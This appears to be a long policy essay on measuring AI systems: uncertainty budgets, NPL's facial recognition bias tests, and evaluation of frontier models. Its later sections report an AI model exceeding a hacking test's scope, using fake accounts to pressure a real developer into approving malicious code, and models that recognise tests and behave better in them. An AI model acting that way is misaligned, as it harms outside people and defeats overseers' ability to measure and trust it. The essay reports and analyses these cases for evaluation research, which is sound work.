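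This works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. Harris and colleagues give the example of an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time but does so only 80% of the time. The true value would then fall outside the interval for about 20 patients in 100 instead of 5, and the doctor couldn't tell from a single reading. A manufacturer can check by comparing the watch's intervals with cuff readings from many patients.

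One of the methods in the guide, conformal prediction, builds this check into the interval. In the simplest version, the manufacturer takes patients whose true blood pressure is known, finds the error that 95% of the watch's estimates stay within, and uses that error as the ± for new patients. This works with any AI model. But the 95% is an average over all patients, so the intervals could still be too narrow for, say, people with an irregular heartbeat. The 95% also depends on new patients being similar to the earlier ones.

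When an AI system chooses between categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", there is no number to put a ± on. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, a 2025 paper by NPL scientists, proposes giving each category a probability instead. They list five reasons why such a prediction may be uncertain, which for the X-ray tool would be:

- Some of the training images were blurred, or doctors had labelled them wrongly.
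- The image doesn't contain enough information, because a scar and a small tumour can look identical on an X-ray.
- The developers could have chosen a different type of model.
- The training process could have settled on different values for the model's parameters.
- The new patient's X-ray is itself imperfect.

A better model wouldn't help with the scar that looks like a tumour. The hospital would need a different kind of scan. As with the greengrocer's scale, knowing the source of the uncertainty shows where to spend money. But the sources are hard to separate in a large neural network. For their heartbeat example, the NPL scientists used Monte Carlo dropout, in which the network repeats the same prediction many times with random parts switched off. The spread of the answers indicates the combined uncertainty from the data and the model, but doesn't give a figure for each.

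The GUM doesn't yet cover predictions of this kind. Deciding whether a product meets a limit also sorts things into categories, but the GUM's part on this assumes a fixed rule, not one that a computer has learned from data. NPL is well placed to fill the gap because it has a key role in expanding the GUM. However, the 2023 introduction lists six further parts in preparation, and none has classification or machine learning in its title. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) reports that people interviewed by a European metrology network named AI among the areas that lacked guidance on calculating uncertainty.

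### What a budget leaves out

The GUM's list of possible sources of uncertainty begins with an incomplete definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured. A laboratory can often estimate how much uncertainty this adds. If a test defines "correct" vaguely, two doctors will mark the same answers differently, and the gap between their scores gives a rough idea of that uncertainty.

A definition can also be clear but wrong, as with the "see a doctor" score. A computer could count those words without error, so the uncertainty budget would not reveal the problem. Finding it requires a separate check of construct validity.

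Budgets also leave out errors that nobody has noticed. JCGM states that an unrecognised systematic effect can't be part of the calculation and that measures of uncertainty don't account for blunders. Contamination can be such an effect, as can faulty questions like those OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified by re-examining individual tasks.

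## What does an NPL test of an AI system look like?

NPL tested AI systems before the Centre existed. Its most detailed public tests cover the facial recognition software that British police use, and police chiefs, ministers and campaigners have argued about the results since 2023.

Police search for faces in three ways. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with stored photographs of people police have detained. In a live search, a camera films a street and the software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a phone and looks for a match on the spot. Forces across the UK run retrospective searches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales also ran live searches, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology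 office.

### How a face search works

The software finds the face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists, even if the lighting or expression differs. The software then compares the new template with each stored one and gives every pair a similarity score. If a score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

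*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes NPL's test of NeoFace, the software used by the Metropolitan Police in London and by South Wales Police. In about 4,000 searches with still photographs, the highest score for two different people was 0.653, leaving aside a pair of identical twins. Thirteen photographs scored lower than that against a picture of the same person, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes, so no threshold could have accepted every correct match and rejected every wrong one. A threshold of 0.66 would have rejected all thirteen correct matches, while a threshold of 0.60 would have accepted ten wrong ones.

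Testers describe these errors with two rates:

- The true positive identification rate covers people who are in the database. It is the share of searches for them in which the software returns the right person.
- The false positive identification rate covers people who are not in the database. It is the share of searches for them in which the software returns a match anyway.

The false positive rate also grows with the size of the database. A stranger has ten times as many chances of resembling somebody in a database of 10,000 people as in one of 1,000, so as long as the rate is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people in the database.

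### Four hundred people in a crowd

To measure either rate, NPL had to know who was walking past the camera. It couldn't know this for shoppers on Oxford Street, so it added 405 participants to the crowd. Most came from agencies that supply acting extras, and the Metropolitan Police provided cadets aged 12 to 18. The group included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 White participants. On five days in July and August 2022, they walked past police cameras in central London and Cardiff, about ten times each. After every walk they had a barcode scanned, which recorded who had passed and when.

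The police were looking for real suspects on those days, and none of the participants were on the police watchlist. NPL later replayed the saved video against its own watchlists. When a list included the participants' photographs, each of the roughly 4,000 walks was a chance to recognise someone correctly. When it didn't, any match to a participant was false.

NPL added about 178,000 custody photographs to its lists, in roughly equal numbers for Asian, Black and White men and women. The Metropolitan Police had always used fewer than 10,000 images, but a list of that size would have produced too few false matches to compare groups. Mansfield divided the measured false positive rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a 10,000-image list.

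| Threshold | People on the list recognised | False positive rate, 178,000 images | Estimated rate, 10,000 images | False alerts in a crowd of 38,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 25 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 10 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 5 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | under 2 |

The last column applies Mansfield's estimates to the busiest day on Oxford Street, when about 38,000 people passed. At a threshold of 0.60, ten of the 4,000 walks (0.25%) led to a false match. Dividing that rate by 17.8 gives 0.014%, or about five of the 38,000 people.

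Suppose 20 people on the watchlist also walk past that day. At a threshold of 0.56, the software would recognise about 19 of them and raise 25 false alerts, so most of its alerts would be wrong. At 0.60, it would recognise 17 and raise five false alerts. Whether avoiding 20 false alerts is worth missing two more wanted people depends on what the wanted people have done and how officers treat the people they stop. NPL did not measure either of these.

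Mansfield's headline figures for 0.60 are slightly different, with 89% of people recognised and one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. NPL got these by letting the software process faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera. It chose those settings after seeing the software's results on the same footage, so the 89% may be slightly too high.

False alerts may be rarer in practice. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. At a rate of one in 6,000, they would have got more than 80. A shorter watchlist or a higher threshold could explain the difference.

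### Did the software treat everyone equally?

At 0.60, the software recognised 87% of women and 90% of men. By ethnicity, it recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black participants. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%. Mansfield found none of these differences statistically significant, though the result for Black women narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05 (p = 0.051).

The software recognised people under 21 significantly less often, at 84%, but this may have been mostly because of crowding rather than their faces. Most of them were cadets who all came on the busiest day, and in a dense crowd taller people block the camera's view of shorter ones. That day the software recognised 91% of participants taller than 170 cm and 77% of shorter ones.

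The false-match results are more contentious. At 0.60, with the looser settings, the software falsely matched seven participants. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were White. Mansfield reported no statistically significant imbalance, and the Metropolitan Police claimed that the study had found no significant bias.

About 55% of the participants in the three ethnic groups were Asian or Black. If everyone had been equally likely to trigger a false match, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is roughly 0.55⁷, or only about 1.5%. That probably overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. But the pattern was much clearer at 0.56, where the software falsely matched 22 Black, eight Asian and three White participants. Mansfield found that imbalance significant.

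Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* reports that an academic who led an independent review thinks the study doesn't substantiate claims of bias-free operation. That seems right, because seven people are too few to show that a system is fair. With ten times as many participants, NPL would have expected about 70 false matches at the same threshold, which would probably have settled the question.

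NPL's definition of fairness makes this worse. It counts a system as "equitable" if outcomes don't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if it is too small to matter in practice. Under the second condition, a system is more likely to pass if the test has fewer participants, and almost any system would pass with only ten.

The third condition is a better defence of the result. Mansfield estimated from the still photographs that a Black man who isn't on a 10,000-image watchlist has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of triggering a false alert at 0.60, compared with less than 1 in 10,000 for a White man. With the 1,000-image lists typical in South Wales, the chance is below 1 in 100,000 for every group. It is reasonable to call the difference inconsequential in South Wales, but harder to do so in London, where tens of thousands of people may pass a camera in a day.

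### Are extras a fair substitute for the public?

The participants were easier to recognise than most people wanted by the police would be. NPL asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. It also photographed them within a day or two of their walks, whereas a police photograph may be years old. All five days were sunny. The analysis by ethnicity left out people of mixed or other backgrounds.

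Mansfield acknowledges most of this and suggests further tests with older and poorer images. NPL also had good reason to use participants of known identity and treat them all alike. It could count errors among these participants, whereas it had to disregard any match between a member of the public and a custody photograph because it couldn't establish whether the match was correct. Treating participants alike also made comparisons between groups fairer. The recognition rates are therefore probably too high for real suspects, but the comparisons between groups are more trustworthy.

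NPL also tested retrospective searches. The software ranked the right person first out of about 178,000 images for every photograph NPL submitted. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes this as no demographic variation in performance. But NPL measured only whether the software finds people who are in the database. If the person isn't there, a search without a threshold still returns a list of the nearest faces, all of them wrong. A later test of different software covered this case and found much worse results.

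### The national database

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share intelligence, including about 19 million custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results. The company Cognitec supplies the software. Officials commissioned the test in the winter of 2023, and the government published the results on 4 December 2025.

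The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. NPL reused the photographs of 401 participants from the 2022 study and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

Lowering the match threshold helped the software find more people but sharply increased false matches. At 0.9 it made no false matches but found only 91.9% of the people it should have. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. At 0.7 it found 99.8%, but about a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database returned a match. These thresholds can't be compared with NeoFace's because each product scores similarity differently.

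| Group | False positives at 0.85 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 | True positives at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4% | 3.8% | 41.7% | 92.9% |
| Men | 0.1% | 1.5% | 23.2% | 90.8% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% | 97.9% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |

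At 0.8, the differences between women and men, between White people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men were all statistically significant. The average for Black people hides two different problems. The software often confused Black women with someone else, and at strict thresholds it was more likely to miss Black men.

The figure for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate is probably between about 5% and 15%. That error is roughly twice what the same number of independent searches would give, because searches with several photographs of one woman tend to succeed or fail together, like the chatbot's answers about one patient. The gap between the Black and White rates is beyond doubt, but it would be unwise to quote their ratio, which is over 100, because the White rate of 0.04% seems to come from a single false match.

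In a retrospective search, a false match mainly harms the person whose stored photograph comes up, since police may start to investigate them. Who is falsely matched depends on the software and on whom police are looking for. When NPL gave each group equal weight in the searches, Black women made up 37% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers instead, their share fell to 9%. NPL concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the software.

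That is true of the totals, but the bias remains. In the arrest scenario, White people account for about 82% of the searches but only 43% of the wrong top matches, while Asian people account for 8% and 31%. Some of this disparity arises because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers of each group.

The real database is also about 100 times larger. Under the proportional scaling that Mansfield used, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become roughly 20% in a search of the whole national collection. This estimate is crude, and officers may be able to narrow a search first, but NPL's rates are not the error rates of actual police searches.

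### Who sets the threshold?

Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, objected to the first study because the remedy for bias was a setting that police controlled. This concern proved better founded than the group's account of the findings, which was partly wrong. It said the study confirmed significant sex bias, but the differences between men and women were small and not statistically significant.

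Perala (2023) reports that South Wales Police used the 2023 study to help justify restarting live face recognition. NPL had recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces complained that a less biased version of the national database's system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to reverse the change. The reversal lowered the threshold and left the software unchanged. DESIblitz quotes the police lead for the database as saying that police did not take the decision "lightly" and made it to protect the public.

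NPL's results don't settle the complaint about the stricter threshold, because NPL tested only clear photographs. With those, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 would cut the false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2% and lose only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches. A blurred image from a security camera may score much lower even against the right person, so the stricter threshold could lose many more genuine matches in real investigations, though the test doesn't show how many. NPL notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

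The Home Office's summary doesn't give the threshold for the operational setting. The Home Office says that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, but is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Judging by NPL's table, a rate above 99% implies a threshold of 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

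It was also slow to disclose the bias. Home Office ministers first learned of it in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the government didn't publish the results until 14 months later. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

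Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the tested software to 2020 and notes that Cognitec has since updated it several times.

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything. A trained operator checks each possible match, then an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. NPL's tests did not cover these human checks, so ministers asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the system.

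The inspectors reported in November 2026, in the same week as the Centre's launch. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries. Some didn't check enough before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so a search could falsely match someone who shouldn't have been in the database.

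These findings undermine the claim that human checks reliably make up for the software's bias, though they don't show how often the checks fail. They also support NPL's principle of measuring whole systems. A fuller test would give trained operators a mixture of right and wrong matches, count how many wrong ones they accept, and check whether that number differs by ethnicity.

Ministers are now replacing the software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service and found no differences in performance between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. In December 2025 the Home Office said police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*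 (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office called it "highly accurate and without bias". This description omits the settings, which caused the problem with the existing software. Forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027.

The same announcement includes plans for a law on police face recognition, a requirement for independent bias testing, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing overseers. If it can also require forces to publish their thresholds, outsiders could look up the error rates for those thresholds in NPL's tables.

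### Why faces are easier to measure than most things

Face recognition suits a measurement laboratory unusually well because the task is narrow and has a right answer. The system has to decide whether two images show the same person, and NPL knew the answer because it had recruited the people and scanned their badges. Nobody has to debate what "the same person" means, whereas doctors might debate what counts as safe advice.

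In both studies, NPL followed the first two parts of ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing biometric systems and reporting their performance. The Centre hopes to write similarly detailed procedures for other AI systems. For biometrics, an international committee had already done much of that work.

The photographs and video from 2022 now serve almost as a reference data set. NPL used them for the Cognitec and Idemia tests, and again for a live system from Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Testing every product on the same faces makes the results much easier to compare. But all four tests rely on the same 400 or so people, whom NPL photographed over a few summer days, so they could all miss a fault that appears only with old photographs or blurred footage.

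## Do these methods work for the most capable AI systems?

NPL can't assume that highly capable AI systems work the same way in its tests as they do in use, whereas a face recognition program works the same way in the tests as on Oxford Street. In its contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology asked for research on evaluation and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". The notice doesn't define the phrase, but in 2026 the obvious candidates are general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, particularly when they work as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

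A test that went wrong in July 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it normally did, and the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

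### Long tasks and short-lived tests

A laboratory that scored only whether the model retrieved the flag would have missed the attack on the developer. Flags look easy to score because, like face matches, they have a yes-or-no result. To count behaviour like the attack, evaluators have to define what is outside the scope of the task and then search long records of what the agent did. The definition will have gaps because agents find routes that nobody thought of, so two laboratories could agree on every flag and still disagree about how many runs went outside the task's scope.

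When tasks are long, small differences in an agent's success rate at each step have a large effect on how often it completes the task. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and has a 99% chance of success at each. It will complete the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 98.5% chance at each step, it will complete the task 22% of the time, and with 99.5%, 61%. So an error of half a percentage point in measuring the success rate at each step becomes an error of 15 to 24 points in the estimated completion rate.

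Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, which makes a calculation from single steps even less reliable. Running whole tasks is safer, although their cost keeps the number of results small. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with an uncertainty of about ±12 points at *k* = 2, assuming the runs were independent.

The 21% rate is also specific to one set-up. If the internet had been disconnected, the model could not have reached real people and the rate would have been zero, though the model would have been no better behaved. AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default, so its later results won't be directly comparable. Results can depend just as much on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

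A protocol can fix the wording of a prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. But evaluators of dangerous abilities usually want to know how much a determined attacker could get out of the model, and fixing these conditions doesn't establish that. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

AI tests also become outdated. A metal cylinder defined the kilogram for 130 years, far longer than OpenAI supported either SWE-bench Verified or its replacement. Even a sound test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. If two models score 98% and 99% on 500 questions, their results differ by only five questions, so a few faulty questions could reverse their ranking.

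The models also change. By 9 September, about two months after the incident, Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5, called Mythos 5.1. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. The investigation was still worth publishing because it found similar problems in other models, but anyone deciding whether to use Mythos 5.1 would have needed new results. A four-year programme that produced definitive studies of individual models would always lag behind the latest models. NPL would do better to develop procedures that other people can rerun in a day or two whenever a new version appears.

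All of this makes measurement harder, but the same logic still applies. A laboratory can define the task more carefully, describe the set-up, run more trials and report the uncertainty honestly.

### When a model recognises a test

Metrologists normally assume that measuring something either leaves it unchanged or changes it by a known amount. A cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, but a physicist can calculate by how much and correct the reading. An AI model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, and there is no standard way to correct for the difference.

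In a precedent from the car industry, US regulators accused Volkswagen in 2015 of programming diesel cars to detect the standard laboratory test and run their full pollution controls only then. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but repeating the test would have given the same misleading result. Researchers noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detection software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no line of code for an inspector to find.

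*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could tell which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Gemini and the humans both did better on agent tasks than on ordinary chats. Sorting records on request is different from noticing a test unprompted, and today's models are much more capable than the ones in the study.

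Evaluators can underestimate how often a model does harm in real use if it recognises some tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *r* of real tasks. It recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, and in the rest it behaves as it would in real use. Evaluators then observe harm in a share *t* = (1 − *q*)*r* of tests. With an invented *r* of 5%, they observe harm in 5% of tests if the model recognises none of them, but in only 1% if it recognises 80%.

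If the observed rate of unsafe behaviour falls from 5% to 1% between two versions, the newer model may be five times safer, or it may be better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

In principle, evaluators could recover the real rate by dividing the observed rate by (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of tests the model recognises. But an observed rate of 1% means a real rate of 2.5% if the model recognises 60% of tests, and 20% if it recognises 95%. Running the test more often would make the observed rate more precise but would not reduce the much larger uncertainty about *q*. An uncertainty budget for a safety test should therefore include an entry for recognition, which at present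 would often be the largest.

The July incident shows that even the direction of the error is uncertain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI rebuilt the original test as a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. In the formula, a model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, but in the original incident that belief may have made Mythos 5 behave worse, because it treated real people as part of a game.

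Attacking characters in an exercise harms nobody, but Järviniemi and colleagues give two good reasons to think such a result may still reveal how a model would treat real people. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. And the people in the original incident were real, so a mistaken belief that they were simulated did not protect them. The AISI researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, but good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is still weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

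Hoffmann recommends monitoring AI systems in use, which is the closest equivalent to measuring exhaust on the road. To show with 95% confidence that a rare behaviour occurs in fewer than one task in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks without a single case. The large developers have records of far more tasks, but an outside laboratory would need their permission to see the records, and users might reasonably object to sharing them.

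NPL could still write a protocol for separately measuring how often a model recognises tests, using a mixture of test records and real ones, and ask laboratories to report that figure beside every safety score. The safety score would still not be an estimate of behaviour in real use, but a buyer would at least know whether a reassuring result came from a model that rarely recognises tests or one that nearly always does.

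### Two public bodies with overlapping jobs

AISI already does much of the work that the phrase "highly capable AI systems" suggests, on a far larger scale than NPL can. By January 2026 it had tested 30 frontier models (the most advanced of their time), according to the UK government's progress report.

| | AI Security Institute | Centre for AI Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and another £120 million announced in October 2026 | £10.5 million over four years |
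| Staff | Over 100 researchers in January 2026 | Enough money for perhaps 17 |
| Frontier models tested | 30 by January 2026 | None announced |
| Main concern | Serious risks from the most advanced AI | Methods for testing AI of many kinds |
| Main partners | AI developers and security agencies | Assurance firms, standards bodies and other metrology institutes |

Ministers do not appear to have published an explicit division of labour, so outsiders have to infer one. When Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, he told UK Parliament that its work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said it was committed to research on the most serious emerging risks, including cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel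 Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a June 2026 answer, a minister called AISI "a centre of UK expertise" for the most advanced systems (UK Parliament, 2026).

NPL's role, by contrast, is to work with industry. In NPL's January announcement, its chief executive said the laboratory would lead in "developing and validating scientifically robust technical AI assurance capabilities". Together, these statements suggest AISI finds out what the most advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, while NPL works out how anyone should test an AI system and report the result.

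In practice, the roles of the Centre and AISI overlap. The chief executive also gave national security as one of the Centre's purposes. Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes the Centre as bringing research, testing and industry collaboration into "a single national capability", which is a strange description given that AISI has over 20 times the funding. AISI, meanwhile, has moved into methods. Besides the technical standards that HM Treasury is funding, it has published guidance on weaknesses in evaluation, according to Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026).

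AISI's work also overlaps with that of ordinary assurance firms. According to the June answer, AISI carried out the largest study yet of attacks on AI agents and identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities across sectors including finance, healthcare and customer support. A hospital that uses an AI agent to book appointments would want to know about those vulnerabilities but might not know which of the two bodies to ask.

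Some overlap is harmless, and two public laboratories may even benefit from checking each other's methods. But it would be wasteful for NPL to spend its small budget learning to run the kind of hacking test that AISI already runs. The July incident is another reason for caution, because even an institute with over 100 researchers accidentally affected outsiders.

### Why early access matters

A metrologist can buy a steel bar to measure, but nobody outside Anthropic can test the company's unreleased models without its permission, and AISI has no legal power to insist. If a model is released publicly, AISI can test it then, but any harm may already have begun, and the public version has safeguards that hide what the model could do without them. AISI could test Mythos 5 with the safeguards off only because Anthropic cooperated.

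Early access doesn't give AISI the power to stop a launch. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, before their launch, and that the company had released the model anyway. The minister replied that AISI had tested both before launch and that officials had used the time to advise companies on the risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Early access is still valuable because a hospital or bank can use a few weeks' warning of a powerful hacking tool to repair its systems.

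In September 2026 AISI lost some of its access to unreleased models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that, for the first time, AISI had not helped test an Anthropic model before release. On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which appears to be the reason.

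The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so AISI couldn't buy access as an ordinary customer.

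On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed the decision. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026), but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Kelly's report came 15 days before Politico's, so AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days. The gap may have been longer, because the Telegraph reported that American companies could share their models again, which doesn't establish when any of them did.

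A month-long gap is significant when a model's successor can appear in two months, but the reason for the gap matters more. British ministers had done nothing to cause it and, as far as is publicly known, the developers hadn't asked for it. A law requiring developers to submit models for testing might not have prevented it, since an American company would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

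NPL is in a weaker position because it does not appear to have an access agreement with any leading developer. It can partly work around this by developing its methods on open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models are well suited to research on repeatability and reproducibility because a downloaded model stays the same unless someone changes it, and another laboratory can run the same version. AISI could then apply the methods to models that only it can access. Some methods would fail on those models, especially if the stronger models were better at recognising tests, but NPL would also learn from the failures.

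### Which body should lead?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if AISI can no longer rely on early access to new models, it needs other ways to be useful. They want it to anchor the UK's assurance industry. It would maintain Inspect, its free evaluation software, as a common tool for assurance firms, developers and public bodies. New firms could then start up more cheaply and recruit people who already know the software.

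AISI would also help the government write requirements for "sovereign assurance", meaning British firms that can evaluate AI to a high standard for uses such as critical national infrastructure. The accreditation service, UKAS, would check which firms met the requirements. Approved firms would get public contracts and could use their status to win private customers.

The proposal on public contracts is the stronger half of the argument. Demand is low, as attendees at the Glasgow workshop complained, and neither better software nor better measurement creates customers by itself. A government could create demand by refusing to buy AI for a power station without an approved evaluation. But AISI's part would be to write technical requirements, which NPL could also do, perhaps more easily for the many systems that aren't frontier models.

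Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that no other public body is better placed, but they don't discuss NPL or the Centre. They also date the roadmap's forecast of a nearly £20 billion market to 2030 instead of 2035, which makes that market look closer than it is.

AISI still has Inspect, far more money and staff than NPL, and experience with models that NPL has never tested. An assurance firm that wants to know whether an agent could attack a company's network should learn from AISI.

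Most buyers of assurance, however, have more ordinary questions. A hospital wants to know how many tumours its X-ray tool misses, and an employer wants to know whether its recruitment software treats women fairly. Kyle put questions like the employer's outside AISI's main focus, so ministers would have to change the institute's purpose, not just give it another task. They would have to do this while the institute is dealing with models that can attack third parties during a test.

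Another drawback is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. If it also set the requirements assurance firms used to judge those developers' products, a strict requirement could lead them to withdraw access. NPL has no such access to lose, and it already works with the standards committees and foreign laboratories that would have to agree on a common method.

NPL should probably lead on general assurance, and AISI on the most capable systems and critical infrastructure. NPL could meet the contract's focus on highly capable AI by researching methods, such as how to state the uncertainty of 43 expensive runs or how to report that a model recognises when it is being tested. If NPL builds its protocols in Inspect, somebody will have to guarantee that the software is maintained, because an assurance firm that bases its business on a free government tool needs to know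 that it will still work in five years.

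## Can laboratories in different countries reach the same result?

A British company that sells X-ray software in France, Japan and the United States would like all four countries to accept one laboratory's test result. Neither NPL nor AISI can arrange that alone. National metrology institutes have largely solved this problem for physical measurements by recognising each other's calibration certificates.

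### How metrology institutes check each other

In 1999, national measurement institutes signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, an agreement to accept one another's certificates. Around 100 countries now take part. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental organisation near Paris, coordinates the arrangement. To have its certificates accepted, an institute must publish what it can measure and how precisely, let foreign experts review those claims, and take part in interlaboratory comparisons.

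In a typical comparison, one institute sends the same object, such as a steel weight, to each of the others in turn. Each institute measures it with its own equipment and reports a result and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. If a result looks odd, the organiser asks that institute to check for mistakes but doesn't reveal whether its figure was too high or too low. All the results, including any outliers, then go into a public database.

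Suppose three institutes measure a nominal 1 kg steel weight. Institute A finds it 0.10 mg too heavy, with an expanded uncertainty of ±0.06 mg. B gets 0.16 ± 0.08 mg and C gets 0.40 ± 0.08 mg. To judge whether two results agree, a metrologist divides their difference by their combined uncertainty, √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²). A ratio of 1 or less counts as agreement.

| Pair | Difference (mg) | Combined uncertainty (mg) | Ratio | Agree? |
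|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3.0 | No |
| B and C | 0.24 | 0.113 | 2.1 | No |

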